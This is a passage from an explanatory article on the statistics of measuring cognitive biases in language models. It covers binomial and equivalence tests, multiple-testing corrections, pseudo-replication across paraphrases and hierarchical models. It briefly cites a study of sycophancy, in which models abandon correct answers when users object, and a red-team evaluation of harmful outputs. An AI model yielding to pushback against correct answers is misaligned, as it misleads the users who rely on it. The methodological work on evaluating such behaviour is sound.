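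Showing that an error rate is near chance takes a lot of data. With 100 responses, only error counts of 49, 50 and 51 pass the test for the band 0.4 to 0.6. If the rate were 0.6, the probability of 51 or fewer errors would be 0.042, but the probability of 52 or fewer would be 0.064. A model that picks at random gives one of the passing counts only 24 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 220 responses, while detecting an error rate of 0.7 with the same probability takes 49.

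The researcher has to choose the band before seeing the data, since almost any result fits inside a wide enough band. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data and therefore calls them "exclusion bounds". They rule out effects above a certain size but don't establish that smaller effects are negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports the tightest margin that the data support, instead of a pass or a fail. For 500 errors in 1,000 responses, that margin is about 0.027 on either side of 0.5. Reporting the margin this way is sensible when nobody can justify a particular band.

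Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) use equivalence tests in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They collected 20 responses per question for each version of the prompt, and they never report that there was no effect just because a p-value was above 0.05. Moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the question made Llama-3.1-8B give in 5.1 percentage points less often. For Qwen3-4B the change was 0.7 points, and an equivalence test confirmed no meaningful effect.

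Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models for six biases and classified the biases as present in the human direction, reversed or absent. These categories resemble wrong, right and inconclusive, but "absent" is a stronger claim than "inconclusive". The study had only five scenarios per bias, too few for a nonsignificant average to show by itself that a bias is absent.

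### Twenty prompts with the same error rate

Suppose a model answers incorrectly 70 percent of the time on each of 20 two-option prompts. The table gives the average number of prompts in each class for different numbers of responses per prompt.

| Responses per prompt | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 19.6 | 0.4 |

Every row uses the same model and prompts. A researcher with ten responses per prompt might report that the model has trouble with a few versions of the problem and that the rest are unclear. With 100, the same researcher would report that it fails on nearly all of them.

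The number of prompts in each class therefore depends on the sample size as well as the model, so comparing these counts across studies can be misleading. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi collected ten responses per task, while Bini and colleagues collected 100 per question. If both had applied the three-way rule, Bini and colleagues would have classified more prompts as right and more as wrong, even if the models had been equally biased.

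Small samples also make the counts unstable. With ten responses per prompt, the number of wrong prompts is between one and five in about 90 percent of experiments and zero in 4 percent. Two teams could test the same model on the same 20 prompts, and one could find one wrong prompt while the other finds five, without either making a mistake.

All 20 prompts in the first row have the same error rate. The three classified as wrong produced nine or ten errors each by chance, so they are not harder than the others.

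### Worse than chance and reliably wrong

Six errors in six responses are enough to call a prompt wrong, with a two-sided p-value of 0.031. Many readers would take such a result to mean that the model reliably makes this error, but it supports much less than that. If every one of n responses is wrong, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit for the error rate is

0.05^(1/n)

For six responses, this is 0.61. The data rule out random picking, but the model could still get the prompt right more than a third of the time.

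*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the same formula to a program that translates ordinary language into a systems-engineering language. The program succeeded in all 604 cases, which puts the lower limit for its success rate at 99.5 percent.

To claim that an error is reliable, a researcher first has to choose a threshold for the error rate, then test against it instead of one half. If the threshold is 0.9, a run of 29 errors is enough, because a model with an error rate of exactly 0.9 would get 29 out of 29 samples wrong less than 5 percent of the time (0.9^29 = 0.047). A run of 28 is too short, since 0.9^28 = 0.052.

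| Error rate to rule out | Errors in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 or lower | 9 |
| 0.8 or lower | 14 |
| 0.9 or lower | 29 |
| 0.95 or lower | 59 |
| 0.99 or lower | 299 |

The same numbers apply to reliably correct answers. A researcher needs 29 correct responses in a row to show that the error rate is below 10 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also arrives at 299 for the number of safety-test prompts that must all produce no harmful output to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent.

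A model with an error rate of 0.95 is above the 0.9 threshold, but it produces the required 29 errors in a row only 23 percent of the time. The researcher can allow for exceptions by planning a larger sample, in which 45 errors out of 46 or 59 out of 61 would also be enough. The researcher has to fix the plan in advance, because extending the sample after each exception is again testing until the result is significant.

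The threshold of 0.9 and the confidence level of 95 percent are separate choices. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for checking systems trained by trial and error, says that the confidence level limits statistical uncertainty, while the threshold depends on how much risk the user will tolerate. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent while keeping the threshold at 0.9 increases the required run from 29 to 44.

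### A consistency rule based on ten repetitions

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) try to measure reliability directly in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, presented at the AAAI conference. They ask a model each multiple-choice question ten times. If at least nine answers are identical, the model is SURE of the question, and otherwise it is UNSURE. A SURE question counts as right if the repeated answer is correct and wrong otherwise. On a two-option prompt, this gives the same three classes as the binomial test with ten responses.

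They choose the cutoff differently, by comparing the model with an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the correct answer with a known probability. They calculate how high this probability must be for the oracle to practically always reach a given score. On a four-option question, it is 0.93 for at least six correct answers out of ten, which they consider too lax, and more than 0.9999 for ten out of ten, which they consider excessive. They settle on nine, which corresponds to 0.99, and call a model that passes "0.99-consistent".

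That name overstates what the test shows. An oracle with a success rate of 0.99 gets at least nine out of ten 99.6 percent of the time, so failing the test (UNSURE) is strong evidence against 0.99-consistency. Passing it (SURE) is only weak evidence for 0.99-consistency, because much less consistent models often pass. A model with a rate of 0.9 passes 74 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.8 passes 38 percent of the time. Nine identical answers out of ten show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is above about 0.61.

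The rule is still useful for comparing models, because it applies the same test to all of them. Pinhanez and colleagues tested models that are now old, using the general knowledge benchmark MMLU-Redux and MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Most of the small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, were SURE of about 50 to 85 percent of the questions at low temperature. Three medium-sized models, with 50 to 80 billion parameters, were SURE of 96 to 99 percent of the general knowledge questions at their best settings.

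Average accuracy showed little of this variation. On the general knowledge questions, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-instruct only from 64.5 to 61.6 percent, but the share of questions on which it was SURE fell from 79 to 50 percent. The share of all questions that it consistently got wrong fell from 22 to 7 percent, so many of the errors it made consistently at 0.3 were no longer consistent at 1.0.

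Consistency is also weak evidence of correctness. BioMistral-7B, a model trained on medical texts, was SURE of 75 percent of the medical questions at a temperature of 0.3, but only about a third of those answers were right. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, an extended version of the study, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) note that there are some questions a model must *never* answer in a particular way, such as by encouraging suicide. Ten repetitions are too few to show that a model never, or almost never, gives such an answer.

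### Testing many prompts at once

Each prompt adds another chance of a false alarm. If a model picks at random, ten responses lead to a label of right or wrong 2.1 percent of the time. For 20 prompts, the probability of at least one such label is

1 − (1 − 0.0215)^20 ≈ 0.35

With 20 responses per prompt, it rises to 57 percent, because the exact test is then less conservative.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false alarm at most 5 percent. For 20 prompts, each p-value has to be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. A prompt with ten responses then counts as wrong only if all ten are errors (p = 0.002), since nine errors give a p-value of 0.021. Hagendorff and Fabi used this correction when they compared models in 2023.

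The Bonferroni correction reduces statistical power. In the example with an error rate of 0.7 on every prompt and ten responses per prompt, it lowers the average number of prompts classified as wrong from 3 to about 0.6, and more than half of all experiments find no wrong prompts. With 100 responses per prompt, the correction raises the threshold from 61 errors to 66, and about 17 of the 20 prompts are still classified as wrong. Bonferroni is therefore practical when many responses are easy to collect, but it makes ten responses per prompt nearly useless for detecting anything short of near-certain errors.

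Holm's method gives the same guarantee but loses slightly less statistical power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a different aim. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

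p(i) ≤ (i/m) × 0.05

where i is its position in the list and m is the number of tests. That result and all those before it are significant.

For 20 prompts with ten responses each, Benjamini-Hochberg lets every prompt with nine or more identical answers keep its label if there are at least nine such prompts. Otherwise, only the unanimous prompts keep theirs. This is because nine identical answers out of ten give a p-value of 0.021, which satisfies the condition only from the ninth position on. When the error rate is 0.7, the model hardly ever reaches nine such prompts, so Benjamini-Hochberg almost always keeps the same labels as Bonferroni. When it is 0.9, about 15 prompts qualify on average and nearly always keep their labels, compared with seven under Bonferroni.

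In exchange, the researcher has to accept some false discoveries without knowing which they are. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the procedure to 166 tests, of which 77 remained significant. It would not be surprising if up to 5 percent of those, about four, were false alarms. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in how models explain success and failure, used Benjamini-Hochberg for its main results and Holm as a stricter check, which left fewer findings.

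A less obvious drawback is that a prompt's label now depends on the other prompts. A prompt with nine errors in ten answers may be labeled wrong in one set of 20 prompts and inconclusive in another. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether models' preferences are coherent across graded versions of a question, limits this effect by treating all the tests for one model as one group, so a model's results don't depend on which other models were in the study.

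Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on the consequences of a mistake. Rice and Krakauer show that if the harms from wrong labels add up, the best policy is to test each prompt at the ordinary significance level. This would suit a developer who rewrites each wrong prompt separately. If a single mistake would invalidate the whole conclusion, as when a paper claims that a model shows the bias on at least one prompt, a Bonferroni-type correction is appropriate. If the share of mistakes in a list of findings matters most, the best policy resembles the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

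### Treating the labels as differences in kind

If a model makes nine errors in ten responses to prompt A and eight in ten to prompt B, prompt A is classed as wrong and prompt B as inconclusive. The two results differ by only one response, and Fisher's exact test for a difference between them gives a p-value of 1. The different labels are therefore not evidence that the model has the bias on A but not on B, or a reason to look for a feature of the wording that explains the difference.

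Even much larger gaps can be due to chance. If one prompt produces nine errors in ten samples and another produces five, the p-value for the difference is 0.14. With four errors on the second prompt it is 0.057, and the difference becomes significant only at three or fewer. Different labels therefore don't establish that two prompts differ, and a researcher who wants to claim that they do has to test the difference itself.

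A prompt can also change class from one experiment to the next. With an error rate of 0.8 and ten responses, a prompt is classified as wrong 38 percent of the time and as inconclusive nearly all the rest. Two identical experiments would give it different labels 47 percent of the time.

*Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) uses the term "dichotomania" for treating significant results as proof of an effect and nonsignificant results as proof of its absence. Earlier studies had found this error in academic researchers, including statisticians. McShane and colleagues put the same questions to twelve versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, collecting 100 responses for each combination of model, wording and p-value.

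One question described a trial in which 52 percent of patients recovered on drug A and 44 percent on drug B, and asked which drug would give a new patient the better chance. All five versions of ChatGPT answered differently depending on which side of 0.05 the p-value fell, even though 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same evidence. Adding a warning from the American Statistical Association against relying on such thresholds didn't help and arguably made things worse. McShane and colleagues ran these tests in August and September 2024, so newer models may do better, but a researcher who has a model write up the results should check the text for this mistake.

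In Kraishan's study, an instruction to repeat the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). It would be wrong to report that the instruction had no effect. Kraishan correctly reports both the reduction and its lack of significance.

### Labels or error rates

Since the labels discard so much information, a researcher could instead report each error rate with its confidence interval. "Eight of ten wrong, 95 percent interval 0.44 to 0.97" is more informative than "inconclusive". *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends similar wording for nonsignificant results, with the interval and a statement that it still includes values of practical importance. Readers can compare the interval with their own baseline or threshold. But intervals don't remove the problem of multiple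 tests, since among 20 intervals at the 95 percent level, about one may miss the true rate.

The labels still have practical advantages. A developer with 200 prompts needs a rule for deciding which ones to rewrite, and an error rate with an interval doesn't provide one. The rule is also easy to preregister, that is, to publish before collecting any data, because it fits in one sentence: "We will collect 50 responses per prompt and class a prompt as wrong if at least 33 are errors, right if at most 17 are, and inconclusive otherwise." This leaves little room for choosing an interpretation after seeing the results. Tomek and colleagues, who mostly warn against misreading nonsignificant results, accept fixed decision rules for preregistered studies and other settings that require formal control of errors. Rice and Krakauer also prefer to keep tests and report a measure of how far to trust each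 result, rather than abandon testing.

A researcher can combine the two forms of reporting in one table that lists the number of errors, the number of responses, the interval and the label for each prompt. Anyone who disagrees with the baseline, the significance level or the correction for multiple tests can then work out new labels from the counts.

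## Moving from single prompts to a claim about a bias

An error count applies only to the exact prompt that was tested, but the claim that a model commits the conjunction fallacy covers every prompt that poses the same kind of problem, including untested ones. Collecting more responses to the Linda problem gives a more precise estimate of the error rate on that prompt, but it doesn't measure the error rate on the café problem, or on the Linda problem with one sentence reworded.

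Andrey Seryakov, a former CERN physicist who now studies AI behavior, compares repeated sampling of one prompt to measuring a cube with a ruler. Measuring the same side several times shows how much the readings vary, but not whether the ruler is accurate. Seryakov once bought two rulers whose centimeters had different lengths. Similarly, finding out how much a result depends on the prompt requires trying other prompts.

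### One set of responses, two p-values

Suppose a researcher writes ten paraphrases of a two-option problem and collects 20 responses to each. The model is wrong every time on eight paraphrases and never wrong on the other two.

Pooling all the responses gives 160 wrong out of 200, with a two-sided p-value below 10^-16 against a baseline of one half. Counting paraphrases instead of responses gives eight wrong out of ten, with a p-value of 0.109, which isn't significant.

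The pooled figure measures the average error rate on *these ten texts*, which is clearly above one half. The pooled test is even too cautious for this purpose, because there is almost no doubt about the average when a model never changes its answer to a given text. The figure by paraphrase estimates how often the model would be wrong across the wider set of wordings from which the ten came. Eight out of ten is compatible with anything from 44 to 97 percent of those wordings, so it does not establish that the model would be wrong on most of them.

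A company whose product uses only ten fixed prompts needs the pooled answer, but a claim that "the model commits the conjunction fallacy" requires an answer that generalizes beyond the prompts tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction between accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark and "generalized accuracy".

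Using the pooled p-value to support the wider claim is called pseudo-replication, because it counts repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. Suppose a model has no overall tendency toward the conjunction, and gets half of all possible wordings wrong every time and the other half right every time. If ten paraphrases are drawn at random, the model will get exactly five of them wrong only 25 percent of the time. With any other split, the pooled count of wrong answers is at least 120 or at most 80 out of 200, and both are significant. The pooled test therefore gives a false alarm in 75 percent of experiments, compared with 2 percent for the test by paraphrase.

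Collecting more responses per paraphrase doesn't help. With 2,000 responses for each one, the pooled p-value in the first example would be smaller than a computer normally prints, but the p-value by paraphrase would still be 0.109.

### How much a repeated response is worth

Most models are less extreme than this, and their error rates vary from one paraphrase to another without all being 0 or 1. The *design effect*, a quantity from survey statistics, measures how much information the repetition wastes:

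design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per paraphrase, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two responses to the same paraphrase are than two responses to different paraphrases. It is 0 if every paraphrase has the same error rate, and 1 if each paraphrase always gets the same answer but that answer differs between paraphrases. In general, ρ is the variance of the error rates across paraphrases divided by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average error rate. For example, error rates with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.25 give a ρ of about 0.3.

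Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would carry the same information about the average. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 200 responses carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. Raising m to 1,000 would increase the total to 10,000 responses, but the equivalent number of independent responses would rise only to about 33. The responses to one paraphrase can never carry more information than 1/ρ independent responses, however many the researcher collects.

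Real values of ρ can be much higher than 0.3. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open-weight models judge whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. They collected ten judgments per item under each of three prompts, 52,500 in all. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Paraphrases of a single problem should usually be more alike than these questions, some of which were much harder than others.

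The 30 conjunction scenarios that Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev are a closer example. Jev was always right on eleven and always wrong on nine. Those 20 scenarios alone imply a ρ of at least 0.69, so the 15,000 responses carried no more information than about 44 independent ones.

### An old mistake in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this problem for half a century. Suppose they want to know whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs, and they time 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Herbert Clark pointed out in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) that studies of this kind treated the people as a sample from a population but treated the words as the whole language. A few unusually easy nouns could then produce a significant difference that would disappear with other words. The psychologists had treated words as a *fixed effect*, which limits the conclusion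 to the words tested, when they needed to treat them as a *random effect*, a sample from a larger set of words.

Tal Yarkoni extended the argument in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) to everything else that a study holds constant, such as the task, the instructions and the laboratory. One of Yarkoni's examples is a replication of the finding that describing a face makes it harder to recognize later. Dozens of laboratories tested more than 2,000 people, but all used the same video of a robbery. The sample gave a precise estimate for that video and hardly any information about others. Similarly, a thousand responses to the Linda problem give a precise estimate for that problem and hardly any information about other problems that test for the same bias.

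Paraphrases aren't a random sample of all possible wordings. The researcher writes them or asks another model to, and ten paraphrases from one author may share habits that other wordings lack. The p-value by paraphrase is therefore also somewhat too low. This is a reason to vary the authors and styles. Pooling doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that wording makes no difference at all.

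The sample also has to match the claim. Ten rewordings of the Linda problem support a conclusion only about rewordings of that problem. Testing for the conjunction fallacy more generally requires different scenarios, with other people, subjects and pairs of statements, and possibly several wordings of each scenario.

### Tests that respect the paraphrases

The simplest remedy is to reduce each paraphrase to one number, its error rate, before testing. The researcher can then count the paraphrases with an error rate above one half, usually leaving out any at exactly one half, and apply the binomial test to that count. This requires few assumptions, but it treats an error rate of 0.55 the same as one of 1. A t-test on the error rates takes their size into account. It divides the difference between their average and the baseline by the standard error, which it estimates from how much the error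 rates vary across paraphrases.

Clustered standard errors keep the individual responses but correct the uncertainty for their grouping. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended them for benchmarks with related questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and found that on some popular benchmarks they were more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones. For an overall share of wrong responses, the formula is

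standard error = √( Σ_j (k_j − m × p)² ) / N

where k_j is the number of wrong responses to paraphrase j, m the number of responses per paraphrase, p the overall share that are wrong, and N the total number of responses. If every paraphrase produces about the same count, the sum is small. If some produce many more errors than others, it grows.

The table applies four tests to two invented data sets, each with 20 responses to each of ten paraphrases. One is the all-or-nothing example. In the other, the model makes 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 9 and 7 errors on the paraphrases, an average error rate of 70 percent.

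| Test against one half | Always wrong on 8, never on 2 | Error rates from 35 to 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled binomial test | below 10^-16 | 0.00000002 |
| Clustered standard error | 0.018 | 0.0006 |
| t-test on the ten error rates | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| Binomial test on paraphrases | 0.109 | 0.109 |

In the right-hand column, the t-test gives good evidence that the average error rate across wordings is above one half. The binomial test on paraphrases misses this because it ignores how far above one half most of the rates are.

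The clustered p-values are too small in both columns. The formula needs many clusters, and statisticians usually want several dozen. With only ten, it underestimates the uncertainty, and the bell curve used to calculate the p-value has tails that are too thin. The t-test corrects for both problems, but it still assumes that the average of the rates roughly follows a bell curve, which is doubtful when every rate is 0 or 1. For data like those in the left-hand column, the binomial test on paraphrases is the safest of the four.

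### Models that include the wording

The *beta-binomial* model estimates both the average error rate and how much the rate varies between paraphrases, using one more parameter than the ordinary binomial. It assumes that each paraphrase has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. The number of errors in the responses to a paraphrase then follows a binomial distribution with that paraphrase's rate.

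Suppose the average error rate is one half and ρ is one third. The beta distribution is then flat, so every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and so is every count of wrong responses from 0 to 20 out of 20. The probability of 20 errors is therefore 1 in 21, compared with about one in a million under the ordinary binomial with the same average. This is why a few prompts that the model always gets wrong can easily make the pooled test significant.

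Zhang and Martinez compared the ordinary binomial with the beta-binomial in a model that estimates a judge's error rates without knowing the correct labels. With the ordinary binomial, the 95 percent intervals for the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set. With the beta-binomial, which adds one parameter, the intervals on the balanced data contained that value about 90 percent of the time, still short of the intended 95 percent.

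A *mixed-effects* model does a similar job and is easier to extend. For one problem with several paraphrases, it can be written in three lines:

k_j ~ Binomial(m, q_j)

ln( q_j / (1 − q_j) ) = β + u_j

u_j ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution". In the first line, the number of wrong answers to paraphrase j, out of m responses, follows a binomial distribution with that paraphrase's own error rate, q_j.

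The left side of the second line is the log odds of an error. It converts a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. An error rate of 0.5 becomes 0, a rate of 0.9 becomes 2.2, and a rate of 0.1 becomes −2.2. On the right side, β is the log odds for a typical paraphrase, and u_j is the amount by which paraphrase j differs from it.

In the third line, these differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is zero, wording has no effect, so pooling is harmless. When the baseline is one half, the null hypothesis that the model does no worse than chance on a typical paraphrase is β = 0.

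Suppose the fit gives β = 1.2 and σ = 1.5. The error rate for a typical paraphrase is then 0.77, but 95 percent of new paraphrases would have error rates between 0.15 and 0.98, and about 79 percent would have error rates above one half. These figures are much closer to what a reader wants to know about a bias than a p-value is. However, they treat β and σ as known, and ten paraphrases give quite a poor estimate of σ.

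Further terms can represent the scenario, the order of the options or the model tested. When the bias only shows up as a difference between two conditions, as with anchoring, one more term is essential:

ln( q / (1 − q) ) = β + u_j + (δ + v_j) × c

Here c is 1 if the prompt contains the biasing cue and 0 if it doesn't, δ is the cue's average effect, and v_j is how much the effect in paraphrase j differs from that average. A mixed-effects model corrects only for the variation it includes, so leaving out v_j assumes that the cue works equally well in every wording. With enough repetitions, the estimate of δ will then look very precise, even if the cue works in two wordings and fails in the rest.

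### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models with Bayesian statistics. It is for data with several levels, where repeated responses belong to questions, questions to subdomains, and subdomains to domains. They argue that models that leave out these levels overstate effects and lead to overconfident conclusions, and that their framework stays stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. This is useful when data are expensive, as in some benchmarks where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

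The stability comes from *partial pooling*, in which each paraphrase's estimate also uses the data from the others. For example, in a beta-binomial model with an average error rate of 0.7 and a ρ of 0.3, a paraphrase with two errors in two responses has an estimated error rate of 0.84, not 1. With ten errors in ten responses, the estimate is 0.94. The more responses a paraphrase has, the less the others influence its estimate.

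This approach takes more work because the analyst has to specify a prior, which describes the parameter values considered plausible before seeing the data, and check that the fitting algorithm has converged. With ten paraphrases, the prior for σ can noticeably affect the result, so it makes sense to try more than one prior.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of data. In a benchmark of AI agents, the estimated effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data under the hierarchical model. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates and could make models appear to differ when they didn't. The paper's models are part of the HiBayES package, so the comparison isn't quite neutral,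 but the result fits what statisticians have long found in other fields.

Some statisticians object to anything simpler than a mixed-effects model. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on the statistics of model evaluations, calls Miller's approach "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and notes that generalized linear models, the family that includes the mixed-effects model, have existed for about 50 years. Luettgau and colleagues also object to t-tests because averaging the responses first discards the variation between repetitions.

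This objection is weak for a study of one bias with the same number of responses to every paraphrase. Random variation between responses makes the paraphrase averages scatter more, so the t-test already allows for it. The more elaborate models are worth using when paraphrases have unequal numbers of responses, when paraphrases are nested within scenarios, or when the researcher wants to know how much of the variation comes from each level.

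### When a bias passes one test and fails the other

*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Pagliaro, 2026) shows how much the choice of level matters. Pagliaro tested eight models from seven families for eleven biases, including anchoring, framing and the sunk cost fallacy. Pagliaro wrote several versions of each prompt with the same meaning and collected 100 responses for each configuration, more than 70,000 in total.

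The study uses an approach from experimental physics. It measures each bias by comparing control prompts with treatment prompts and expresses the result as a Bias Strength Index, a normalized score with a confidence interval. It splits the uncertainty into a statistical part, which comes from the randomness of the responses, and a systematic part, which comes from rewording the prompt. For most biases, the systematic part was larger.

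Pagliaro could test 43 combinations of a bias and a language model. A mixed-effects analysis of individual responses found a significant effect in 27 of them after correction for multiple tests. A stricter test, which required the effect to hold across wordings, found a significant effect in one combination.

The stricter test probably had very little power, so its results don't show that 26 of the 27 effects were illusions. At 100 responses per configuration, 70,000 responses make about 700 configurations, or about eight for each combination of the eleven biases and eight models. If half of those are controls, around four wordings remain per bias and model, and fewer if the total includes the runs in which Pagliaro tested ways to reduce the biases. A binomial test on four wordings can't reach significance, because even four out of four gives a p-value of 0.125. A t-test on four wordings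 needs an average effect more than three times its standard error to reach significance, even before any correction for multiple tests.

So the 27 significant results don't establish biases that hold across wordings, though the 26 that fail the stricter test may still reflect real biases. Pagliaro found framing effects, and a preference for items at the beginning or end of a list, in nearly all the models, so these are the best candidates for a study with more wordings. The question didn't require 100 responses per configuration, and it would have been better to collect some of them from new prompts.

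### How large studies sample scenarios

Wadi and Fredette's 2025 framework addresses the randomness of responses by sampling each prompt repeatedly. The largest bias studies have mostly focused on using many prompts instead.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), by Malberg and colleagues, was an early example. It tested 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 tests set in 200 situations that a manager might face. That is 1,000 tests per bias, or five for each situation. Every model showed a significant bias of some kind. On average, only two biases ran strongly in the opposite direction from the human one: status quo bias (the preference for leaving things as they are) and the disposition effect (the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it). The models are now old, but the design is still good, because the 200 situations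 provide a basis for generalizing about a bias.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates with gaps, such as a craftsman who wants to know the average weight of a tool. They filled the gaps of each template in 25 ways, with different jobs, tools and numbers, and then wrote every filled scenario at five levels of detail. The result was

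220 × 25 × 5 = 27,500 prompts

The researchers ran 20 of the models at several temperatures and the other 25 at one. They collected one response per prompt for each combination of model and temperature, for a total of 2,887,500 responses. Depending on the model, between 17.8 and 57.3 percent of responses were consistent with the bias.

The total of 2.9 million is a poor guide to how well the results generalize, because each bias had between 20 and 40 templates and the 25 fillings of a template differ only in details. For confirmation bias, 20 templates supplied 125 prompts each, or 2,500 in total. If ρ within a template is 0.3, the design effect is 38.2, and the 2,500 responses from one model at one temperature are equivalent to about 65 independent ones. That is still enough to detect a fairly modest tendency, whereas 2,500 fillings of a single template would be equivalent to about three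 independent responses.

Unlike the templates, the five levels of detail are a fixed effect, because Knipper and colleagues chose them deliberately to compare them. More detail reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9 percent, but increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behavior by character and overlook circumstances, by up to 8.8 percent. A study that used only short prompts, or only long ones, could not have detected these effects.

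With one response per prompt, this is the item design on a very large scale. It measures how common biased answers are across scenarios, but it cannot classify a single prompt as right or wrong.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher can collect 200 responses and divide them among wordings in different ways. The table shows how many independent responses would give an equally precise estimate of the average error rate across wordings, for each division and three values of ρ.

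| Paraphrases × responses | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 × 2 | 182 | 154 | 118 |
| 40 × 5 | 143 | 91 | 53 |
| 20 × 10 | 105 | 54 | 27 |
| 10 × 20 | 69 | 30 | 14 |
| 1 × 200 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

More paraphrases are better in every column. If new paraphrases cost nothing, the best division for this purpose is one response to each.

They do cost something, because somebody has to write each one and check that it still has the same correct answer. If a paraphrase costs as much as C responses, the best number of responses per paraphrase is roughly

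m = √( C × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

With ρ = 0.3, this gives about 5 responses per paraphrase if a paraphrase costs as much as 10 responses, and about 11 if it costs as much as 50. Using another model to write the paraphrases lowers the cost, but the researcher should use more than one model for this, since Sovrano and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on which model wrote the dilemmas.

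The best split between paraphrases and repetitions also depends on the model under test. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates variation caused by a question's wording from variation caused by random sampling. On a set of trivia questions, sampling mattered more for smaller models and wording mattered more for larger ones. If the same holds for bias prompts, studies of large models need more paraphrases and fewer repetitions than studies of small ones.

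The main reason not to go all the way to one response each is that the researcher can't estimate ρ without repetition.

For a total of 200 responses, a sensible default is 40 paraphrases with five responses each, which allows a decent estimate of both the average and ρ. If individual prompts also need labels, the researcher can then collect 50 or more responses to a few of them, picked at random. Picking the prompts with the most errors would exaggerate the problem, because some of them will have had five errors in five responses partly by chance. For the same reason, the new count should leave out the original five responses.

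The power table for single prompts also applies to a binomial test on paraphrases, with paraphrases in place of responses. If the model's error rate is above one half on 70 percent of all wordings, a researcher needs 49 paraphrases to detect this with 80 percent power, even if they know each paraphrase's error rate exactly. With ten paraphrases, the power is 15 percent.

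## Whether a repeated error shows a stable trait

If a model gets a prompt wrong in all 29 responses and also gets most paraphrases of it wrong, we might naturally say that the model *has* the bias, much as we say that a person is impatient. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests given to language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish traits, or enduring tendencies, from states, or temporary conditions. An error that reflects a trait should persist through changes unrelated to the bias.

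| What the researcher changes | What a stable trait predicts | Likely explanation if the error disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and option order | The same error on paraphrases | The model reacts to particular words or positions |
| Content | The same error in unfamiliar stories with the same structure | The model repeats something it learned about a famous problem |
| Context | The same error with or without a persona, a label or a hint | The model plays a part or follows a cue |
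| Occasion | The same error weeks or months later | The first result was chance, or the model has changed |

Changing the wording alone is a demanding test, since only one of the 27 effects that Pagliaro found in individual responses also passed the stricter test across wordings. Even an error that persists through all four changes may not be a bias, because the answer may be reasonable.

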